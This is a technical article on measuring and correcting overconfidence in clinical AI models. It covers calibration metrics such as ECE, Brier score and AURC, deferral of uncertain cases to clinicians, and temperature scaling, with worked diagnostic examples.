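# Calibrating overconfident clinical transformers: Monte Carlo dropout, uncertainty flags and human review

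## What a clinical model's confidence is and why it matters when it is too high

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians predictions, diagnoses or recommendations about patients. Much of it now runs on transformers, the family of neural networks behind both chat models and the text classifiers that researchers apply to hospital notes. A transformer that picks a diagnosis can also produce a probability that the diagnosis is right, either as a computed score or as a number written in its answer. The software may display this probability as the model's confidence. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

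A model's confidence can be far higher than its accuracy. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, on 2,816 English exam questions. The model gave more than 99% confidence on 68.9% of the questions and got 65.6% of those right. Those roughly 1,940 answers included about 670 errors, but fewer than 20 would be expected if the confidence were accurate. The model made about 1,240 errors in all, so a hospital that sent clinicians only the answers with lower confidence would have missed more than half of them.

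Stronger models have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, but the gap remains. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models answer 2,000 medical exam questions and rate their own certainty. GPT-5 got 91.1% right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but only fifth in how closely its confidence matched its accuracy, so a buyer cannot infer one from the other.

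### From clinical text to a probability

An encoder model, such as BioBERT or PubMedBERT, takes a text as input and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that update each token's numbers using those of the other tokens. The last layer computes one raw score per label, called a logit. In *MedMCQA*, Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) paired each four-option exam question with each of its options in turn, so the encoder scored four inputs per question.

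The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

In one exam case, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination, white cells in the urine and a negative culture. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. If their logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 65.7. Chlamydia then gets 54.6 / 65.7 = 0.83, and the others get 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so the model's confidence is 83%. Doubling every logit, to 8, 4, 2 and 0, keeps the options in the same order but raises the confidence to 98%. Confidence depends on the size of the logits, and nothing in the formula ties that size to how often the model is right.

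A generative model writes its answer token by token. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities with softmax, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities are therefore for the next token, not for a diagnosis. To get probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions, Mariya asked for only the letter of the correct option, read the probabilities of the option letters at the next position, and rescaled them to add up to 1. This method depends on the prompt's format. With one wording of the prompt's ending, only 26% of Qwen's probability fell on the option letters.

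A free-text answer has no answer letter whose probability can serve as the model's confidence, and one diagnosis can be worded in many ways. Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. However, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) found that nine models typically stated between 90 and 100 out of 100, whether they were right or wrong. In all nine, the probability of the answer letter separated right from wrong answers better than the stated number did.

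### Why training tends to raise confidence

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, which is calculated from cases with known labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A note labeled "pneumonia" counts as 100% pneumonia, even if physicians would have disagreed about it. The loss is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. It never reaches zero, so a larger logit for the correct label always reduces it further.

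This would do no harm if the model could train on unlimited fresh cases. The true probabilities minimise the expected loss, because an overconfident model is penalised heavily whenever it is wrong. But training sets are finite, and a large network can fit nearly all of one. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave what became the standard explanation of the result: once the network classifies almost every training case correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence. They observed this in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its probabilities for unseen images got worse, as measured by the loss, even though its error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

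The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger in deeper and wider networks, and in those with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown what caused the gap, and they tested image classifiers and older text networks, not transformers. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) provide newer evidence on the mechanism in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic and found that the correct logit's lead over the rest kept growing after the networks had memorised their training examples. With weight decay, the lead stopped growing at about 18, which corresponds to a probability within a few hundred-millionths of 1, but without it the lead kept growing. Such certainty is harmless in arithmetic, where a sum has one right answer, but a discharge summary may fit two diagnoses.

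This tendency has exceptions. In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) tested one family of encoder models whose confidence already closely matched its accuracy, and their correction did not help.

### Calibration, risk ranking and two kinds of uncertainty

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

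$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a calibrated model gives 100 emergency patients a diagnosis at 80% confidence, about 80 of them have the condition.

Risk ranking is how well a score orders a model's answers from most to least likely to be wrong, even if the scores don't match the model's actual accuracy. A skin-lesion model that is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence and 60% of those it gives with 95% confidence is badly overconfident, but a dermatologist can still use its scores to decide which lesions to look at first.

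A model can do well on one of these properties and badly on the other. Qwen's raw confidence in Mariya's English test was far too high, but higher confidence still went with fewer errors. Qwen got 9.8% wrong in the fifth of questions where one option had the clearest lead, against 43.9% overall. Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, showed the reverse on Arabic questions. After its confidence was rescaled, confidence and accuracy differed by only about four points on average, but nearly every answer now had a confidence close to chance level, which explains the small gap and meant that confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

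Low confidence can have different sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself. In the first hours, for example, appendicitis and a stomach infection can cause the same pain and nausea, and more training records would not help the model tell them apart, though a scan of the patient might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when a model that locates organs on MRI scans is given a scan of a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right. More or better training data would reduce this uncertainty, but until the model has been trained on it, a clinician who has seen such patients is the better judge.

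A single probability does not show which kind is present or how stable the estimate is. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) resampled a dataset 1,000 times, fitted a simple risk model to each sample and compared the predictions for two heart-disease patients. The patients' average risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviations were 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points. A clinician might accept the first estimate but want more information before acting on the second.

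Real cases do not always fit one of the two kinds. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (Fan, 2025) draws on a medical taxonomy that adds ambiguity, such as when several radiologists read the same image differently. More training data might teach a model how often radiologists disagree without showing which reading is right.

Dropout, the basis of one popular estimate of epistemic uncertainty, began as a training technique. At each training step, the software switches off a random share of the network's units so that predictions don't rely on only a few of them. A network that predicts death in hospital then has to combine age, low blood pressure and signs of kidney failure, because the units that carry any one of them may be switched off at the next step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and estimates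 uncertainty from the spread of repeated predictions for the same patient.

Deferral means withholding the model's answer on a case and sending the case to a clinician. A system that sorts referral letters might handle the routine ones itself and pass a letter about an unusual rash to a dermatologist.

### The test material

Most of the evidence on clinical confidence comes from a few public datasets. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, MedQA, which is drawn from medical licensing exams. Its American part, MedQA-USMLE, has 12,723 questions, many of which describe a patient at length and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the next step. Each question has four options because the compilers deleted one wrong option at random. The best system in 2020 answered 36.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 89% correctly in tests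 by Bentegeac and colleagues.

MedMCQA holds 193,155 shorter questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests, across 21 subjects. According to *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), these questions rely more on knowledge, while the American ones rely more on problem-solving. Both sets are still used, for instance in the benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026). The strongest models now make few errors on them, so researchers have fewer wrong answers for studying how confident models are when they are wrong.

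Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) introduced PubMedQA, a dataset of research questions such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model reads the relevant paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 of the questions, and the public leaderboard uses a test set of 500 (*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, 2025). That is small for a study of confidence, because spreading 500 questions evenly over 15 confidence levels leaves about 33 at each.

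MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV contain de-identified records from a hospital in Boston, including laboratory values, vital signs and clinical notes. Researchers must obtain credentials to use them. A common task is to predict in-hospital mortality from data collected early in a patient's stay. The label is whether the patient actually died before discharge. Most patients survive, so a model that predicts survival for everyone has high accuracy but no clinical use.

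Exam questions leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard. Someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them down without contradiction, and the right answer is always on the list. Pal and colleagues removed questions that had no best answer or relied on images or tables. In a clinic, the true diagnosis may be one that nobody has considered, and softmax over a fixed list will still divide 100% of the probability among the wrong candidates. A scoping review, *Large language models in healthcare*, concludes that benchmark scores reveal little about calibration when clinical data are incomplete, noisy or contradictory. Some direct evidence comes from *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, in which the best models tested were overconfident despite low accuracy on problems designed to defeat routine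 answers. Hospital records do include missing values and noise, but results from predicting mortality at one hospital may not apply to diagnosis or to patients elsewhere.

### The case for a second opinion

A physician who is unsure about an unusual case will often say so and ask a colleague. Kompa and colleagues argue that medical models should likewise be able to indicate when a prediction is too uncertain, so that a person can review the case or order more tests. When they wrote, four of the most cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to do this. With a sepsis alarm, for example, staff could go straight to the patients flagged with high certainty and examine more closely those whose predictions are uncertain. The screen could still show an uncertain prediction, with a warning that a person needs to review it. Kompa and colleagues expect that clinicians would learn over time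 when to accept the output and would trust the system more.

The argument is persuasive as a design goal, but it is not trial evidence. It assumes that a model's uncertainty rises on the cases it gets wrong, including unfamiliar ones, which is not always true. When Hossain and colleagues trained encoder models on MedMCQA and tested them on MedQA-USMLE, an uncorrected model made confident errors on about 21% of the questions the study classed as high-severity. Keyword rules assigned the severity, so the figure does not estimate harm to patients, but it does mean that unfamiliar material will not reliably trigger a request for help. The argument also assumes that the clinician who receives the case has time to review it and does better than the model would have.

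These assumptions suggest that anyone building or evaluating such a system start by measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy on cases the model has not seen, then correct the confidence scale, since some models may need only a simple correction. Estimating uncertainty with methods that need more computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout, makes sense only after these steps, along with tests on clinical tasks of whether those methods find errors that the corrected confidence misses. The next step is to set a review rule that specifies which cases go to a clinician and how many the clinic can handle. The reviewers also need study, because they may ignore a flag or accept a wrong suggestion. Outcomes need checking too, because a rule that catches the model's errors on a benchmark may not change the number of misdiagnosed patients. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, because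 patients, equipment and record-keeping change, and a threshold that worked at launch can stop working without anyone noticing.

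## Measuring overconfidence

To measure overconfidence, an evaluator needs cases with known answers and a record of the model's confidence and whether its answer was right in each case. Most benchmarks already provide both, but developers seldom publish the comparison. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. A hospital that wants these figures will probably have to produce them itself.

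### Collecting the data and drawing the diagram

The test cases must be new to the model, since even extreme confidence looks justified on cases it has memorised. They must also not have been used to fit a correction or choose a threshold, and all records of one patient must be on the same side of the split. Ideally, the cases come from the hospital where staff will use the model. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where the disease is rarer, which a test on more patients from the original hospital would not reveal.

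The evaluator then records one confidence value per answer. For a generative model, this could be a token probability or a stated percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other, so a test of token probabilities is weak evidence that the stated percentage a clinician reads on screen is well calibrated.

A reliability diagram displays the result. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about chest pain, with these results:

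| Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin. For $N$ answers in $M$ bins, with $|B_m|$ answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

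The last column of the table adds up to 0.17, so confidence and accuracy differ by 17 percentage points on average.

ECE does not show the direction of the error. The model's average confidence is 0.84 and it got 68 answers right, so it is overconfident by 16 points overall. The ECE is slightly larger because it uses absolute values, so the model's underconfidence in its lowest bin adds to the total instead of offsetting the other bins. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) calls the signed difference calibration bias and also uses the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

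The sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy matters because models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions. GPT-5 was the best calibrated, and its stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy of 82% to 84%. Lowering its confidence would have widened the gap.

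### Brier score and log-likelihood

A useless model can have a perfect ECE. If 10% of the patients on a ward die, a model that reports a 10% risk for every patient is calibrated. It implicitly predicts that every patient will survive, which is wrong for 10% of them, and its output doesn't help identify which ones.

Two other scores take account of this. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

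$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss from training, applied to whether each answer was right:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[\,y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\,\bigr].$$

Lower is better for both the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. Both are lowest in expectation when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, a property called properness.

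In the chest-pain example, the model's Brier score is 0.24. Reporting a confidence of 0.68 for all 100 answers would give a score of 0.22, so by this measure the model's case-by-case confidence is worse than using the same figure for every answer. If the model instead reported the actual accuracy of each of its three groups (0.75, 0.60 and 0.50), the score would fall to 0.21.

The two scores differ most on extreme errors. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence adds almost 1, the maximum, to the Brier sum, but 6.9 to the NLL sum. A wrong answer at 100% makes the NLL infinite. Chat models sometimes output 100%, so an evaluator who uses NLL has to cap the confidence, at 99.9% for instance, and report the cap.

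A Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. A model that reports the base rate $p$ for everyone scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 if half the patients have the event and 0.0099 if 1% do. A score of 0.01 may therefore be no better than reporting the base rate. The scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the model's score divided by the base-rate score, corrects for this. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that reports the base rate, and in the chest-pain example it is −0.11. Some researchers sum the squared differences over all the labels, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. A model that gives each of four exam options 25% scores 0.75 on that scale.

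### Slope and intercept in clinical prediction

Researchers who build clinical risk models usually describe miscalibration with two fitted numbers. Their models predict the probability $\hat{p}$ of an event such as death or cancer, and they relate it to what happened with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}.$$

The calibration slope is $b$, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the model is overconfident, with predicted risks that are too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. With a slope of 0.63 and $a = 0$, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to an actual risk of 86%, and a predicted 5% corresponds to 14%. The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ when the analyst fixes $b$ at 1. Its target is 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high on average.

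Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give the example of a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients in Europe and America. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04. That intercept alone would lower a predicted 50% to 26%.

Another model had almost the opposite problem. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) used data from 894 women to analyse a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its slope of 0.93 was close to the target, but its intercept was 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. The model still separated malignant from benign tumours well, so a surgeon could have trusted its ranking of patients but not the risk it gave for any one of them.

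The diagram is still needed alongside these two numbers. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, reviewed 40 papers that reported a calibration slope and found that 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration, which it isn't necessarily. A model can have a slope of 1 and still overestimate every risk. Even when both the slope and the intercept are good, the curve can bend away from the diagonal. Van Calster and his co-authors also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which older clinical papers often use, because its p-value doesn't show the direction or size of the miscalibration.

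### Measuring how well confidence ranks errors

A system that sends its least certain cases to a clinician depends on how its confidence scores rank the cases. To test this ranking, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and accepts only the top share. That share is the coverage, and the error rate among the accepted answers is the selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. In the chest-pain example, the error rate is 25% when the clinic accepts the 60 most confident answers, 30% when it accepts 90 and 32% when it accepts all 100.

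AURC is the area under this curve. If $r(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$, then

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc.$$

Error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual AUROC in clinical papers compares patients with and without a disease, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

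The next table shows all of these measures for the same 100 answers. The second row replaces each answer's confidence with its group's actual accuracy, and the third replaces it with the overall accuracy.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier | NLL | Error-detection AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
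| 0.68 for every answer | 0 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Correcting a model's confidence scores can reduce calibration error without changing how its answers rank by confidence, so the scores are no better at identifying mistakes. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy produces an ECE of zero but destroys the ranking. Hossain and colleagues found that a simple correction to PubMedBERT's confidence scores on MedMCQA cut the ECE from 0.255 to 0.081 but barely changed the AURC, which went from 0.376 to 0.375.

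Good ranking does not make up for bad calibration when a treatment rule uses a fixed risk threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second selected 206.

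One weakness of AURC is that a few high-confidence errors can dominate it, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. If the most confident of 100 answers is wrong, the error counts at every coverage level, and at low coverage few correct answers dilute it. That error adds about 0.052 to the AURC, while an error in the fiftieth most confident answer adds about 0.007.

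Confident errors are the most worrying kind in medicine, but their heavy weight here comes from their position in the list, regardless of harm to the patient. In one image dataset, Traub and colleagues found that the most confident "errors" were often ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Hospital labels contain mistakes too, and a few could determine which of two methods looks better.

They propose averaging a different quantity over all coverage levels: the share of all cases, accepted or not, that are both wrong and accepted. The result, called AUGRC, depends only on accuracy and error-detection AUROC:

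$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

It is 0.14 for the original chest-pain scores and 0.16 for the constant ones. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of six image datasets. AURC is still more common, so evaluators might report both and examine the most confident errors by hand.

Tied scores can also cause problems. Chat models often give many answers the same round number, and some software treats each tied answer as a separate step on the curve, in arbitrary order. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends computing the curve only at distinct confidence values.

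### Bins, small samples and rare diagnoses

The number of bins can change the ECE of the same predictions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.85 confidence, of which 95% are correct, and 100 at 0.95 confidence, of which 85% are correct. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE is 0.10. With five bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.8 to 1, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, and the ECE is zero. Tahermazandarani and colleagues used ten bins and Hossain and colleagues used 15, so small differences between their ECE values would mean little.

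Equal-width bins may also be nearly empty. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), 80% to 98% of most models' predictions fell in the two outermost of ten bins, so their expected calibration error (ECE) mainly measures whether the extreme predictions are right. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this, but if a model's confidence is nearly always very high, they may put predictions of 99.1% and 99.4% in different bins and group everything below 90% together. A smoothed calibration curve needs no bins, though its shape depends on the amount of smoothing.

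In small samples, ECE overstates miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model will not be right on exactly 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, and because ECE uses absolute gaps, these chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. With 33 answers in a bin, the average deviation is about 5.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 500 PubMedQA questions, with its answers spread evenly over 15 bins, would have an ECE of about 0.05. Some of the 0.06 to 0.08 that Hossain and colleagues measured for their well-calibrated models, on 350 PubMedQA questions, may be due to chance.

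Bootstrap intervals estimate how much a result could vary by chance. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator does this 1,000 times, recalculates the metric for each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. The ovarian tumour model had a slope of 0.93, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so the data do not show that the slope differs from 1.

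If patients have several records each, the evaluator should resample patients rather than records, since predictions for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. To compare two models, the evaluator must score both on the same resampled cases and should compute the interval for the difference between them. The bootstrap does not remove the upward bias in ECE, because resampling adds its own noise. It also does not normally cover the uncertainty from retraining the model, as *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification* states about its own calibration curve.

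Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Below that, they consider it defensible to report only the slope and intercept. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, a study of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, had 259 validation cases, fewer than the 400 this minimum requires. If the same rule is applied to right and wrong answers, accurate models need large tests. A model that gets 91% of exam questions right, as GPT-5 did in the study by Boie and colleagues, would need more than 2,200 questions to produce 200 errors.

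When only 5% of patients have a condition, most predictions are low and correct, and they fill the lowest bins. Predictions for the few patients who may have the condition then receive almost no weight in the calibration error. Equal-count bins do not help much, because nearly all of them contain only patients without the condition.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, which also describes a system for deferring uncertain cases, propose an imbalance-adjusted ECE. They bin cases by the predicted probability of the condition and mix the usual weights with equal weights for every bin:

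$$\text{ECE}_{\text{Imb}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[(1-\gamma)\frac{|B_m|}{N} + \frac{\gamma}{M}\right]\bigl|\bar{h}_m - \bar{y}_m\bigr|,$$

where $\bar{h}_m$ is the average predicted probability in bin $m$ and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of its cases that have the condition. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the ordinary ECE, and at $\gamma = 1$ every bin counts equally. Strong and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.3$ and ten bins.

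Suppose software screens 1,000 reports for a rare spinal condition. It gives 950 reports accurate risks in the lowest bin and spreads the other 50 evenly over the top five bins, with risks 30 points too high. The ordinary ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which looks excellent. In the adjusted version, each of the top five bins has a weight of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.037, so the adjusted ECE is 0.056. The difference was larger on real spinal MRI reports, where about 95% of the labels were negative. One set of predictions had an ECE of 0.01 and an adjusted ECE of 0.08.

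A drawback of the adjustment is that a bin with two patients gets at least 3% of the weight, however unreliable its gap. That test set had 540 labels, of which perhaps 27 were positive. The value of $\gamma$ is also a judgement, so results with different values are not comparable. The adjusted figure is a useful warning of a problem that the ordinary ECE does not show, but a diagram with the number of patients printed beside each point shows where the problem is.

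### Weighting errors by severity

ECE gives an unjustified 95% confidence the same weight whether the question concerns a vitamin or an insulin dose. It also mixes harmless gaps with dangerous ones. Tahermazandarani and colleagues therefore count confident mistakes directly. Their unsafe confident error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confidence of at least $\tau$:

$$\text{UCER}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\bigl[\hat{y}_i \ne y_i \text{ and } c_i \ge \tau\bigr],$$

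where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ the correct one, $c_i$ the confidence, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the chest-pain example, 15 of the 100 answers are wrong at 0.95 confidence, so the rate at a threshold of 0.9 is 15%. This measure does not consider severity.

Hossain and colleagues define a harmful overconfident error as a wrong answer given with a confidence of at least 0.8 on a question with a severity weight of at least 2.5. They describe the rate as a share of high-severity questions, but their definition does not state the denominator. Anyone who adopts the measure should state the denominator, because a rate over all questions would rise with the number of high-severity questions even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

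The keyword rules sort questions into 13 categories with severity weights from 1 to 3. Drug-name endings such as "-pril" and the phrase "most likely" give a weight of 3, "syndrome" gives 2.5, and "serum" gives 2. The rules are transparent and anyone can rerun them, but they depend on wording, so a question about the most likely cause of a mild rash can receive a higher weight than one about a dangerous serum potassium level.

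The Clinical Uncertainty Score (CUS) applies severity weights to the ECE formula. With $P(b)$ for the share of answers in bin $b$ and $w(b)$ for the bin's severity weight,

$$\text{CUS} = \sum_{b} \bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr| \times P(b) \times w(b).$$

If the three chest-pain bins had weights of 3, 2 and 1, the score would be 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.455. A lower score is better, but unlike an ECE of 17 points, the value has no direct interpretation.

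Hossain and colleagues calculated CUS for 739 combinations of model, method and question category, and found that it had a correlation of about 0.88 with the rate of harmful overconfident errors. In a regression, ECE alone explained 60% of the variation in that rate, and adding CUS raised this to 79%. Severity weighting therefore adds information about this outcome, although some of the gain is built in because the same severity weights are used in both the score and the definition of a harmful error. Changing the weights at random by up to 25% left the correlation between 0.87 and 0.89, which supports the choice of weights but does not test the keyword rules.

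The same researchers demoted another of their indices. The Zero-shot Trustworthiness Index (ZTI) is the harmonic mean of coverage and selective accuracy, the accuracy on the accepted cases:

$$\text{ZTI} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{selective accuracy}}{\text{coverage} + \text{selective accuracy}}.$$

ZTI depends on the confidence threshold, so changing the threshold can make a model look better when it hasn't improved. In the chest-pain example, ZTI is 0.67 if the clinic accepts only the answers with 0.95 confidence, 0.79 if it also accepts those with 0.75, and 0.81 if it accepts everything. ZTI is therefore highest when no answers go to a clinician, even though almost a third of them are wrong. Hossain and colleagues also found that ZTI largely duplicated AURC, with a correlation of −0.70, and they now report ZTI only as a secondary metric.

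### The smallest useful set of metrics

In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022) reviewed 30 studies but could not pool their results because the reporting differed too much. A short common list of what to report would help, provided that each item adds information the others don't.

An evaluation should at least include a reliability diagram with the number of cases in each bin, and average confidence minus accuracy, to show the size and direction of the miscalibration. It should compare the model's Brier score with that of always predicting the base rate, since a calibrated model may still be uninformative. Accuracy and either AURC or error-detection AUROC show how often the model is wrong and whether its confidence can identify the errors. The evaluation should also report coverage, selective accuracy and the share of all answers that are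 both wrong and accepted at the threshold the clinic plans to use. Each result should have a bootstrap interval and the number of errors behind it. ECE is worth adding for comparison with other papers if the evaluator states the bins, and severity-weighted scores are worth adding if clinicians have checked the weights.

Evaluations of models that predict a patient's risk should also report the calibration slope and intercept, and measure whether acting on the predictions helps patients. For the latter, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recommend net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus a weighted share treated unnecessarily. For the ovarian tumour model, they set the threshold for more extensive surgery at a 10% risk of cancer, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. At that threshold, the model's net benefit was 0.44, compared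 with 0.43 for operating extensively on every woman, so the model added little despite its AUROC of 0.91.

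## Correcting the confidence scale with held-out data

When a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, the remedy that takes the least computation is to adjust the confidence it reports without changing the model. The developer fits a rule that converts reported confidence into corrected confidence, using labelled cases that the model did not train on, called a calibration set. The rule often has only one or two fitted numbers and adds almost no computation to each prediction. A method that needs more training or many runs per patient, such as MC dropout, is worth the extra computation only if it works better than this correction.

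### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For the man with pain on urination, the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 gave chlamydia a probability of 0.83. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, with exponentials of 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 12.76. The probability of chlamydia falls to 7.39 / 12.76 = 0.58, and the others become 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the answer is still chlamydia and accuracy stays the same.

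Some software provides the probabilities but not the logits. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. For $T = 2$, taking the square roots of the four original probabilities and dividing each root by the sum of the roots again gives chlamydia 0.58.

To find $T$, the developer runs the model once on the $n$ calibration cases, stores the logits, and searches for the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels $y_i$:

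$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

Mattei and Loureiro prove that this loss is convex in $1/T$, so any minimum the search finds is the global one. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. The system then divides the logits of every new case by the same $\hat{T}$.

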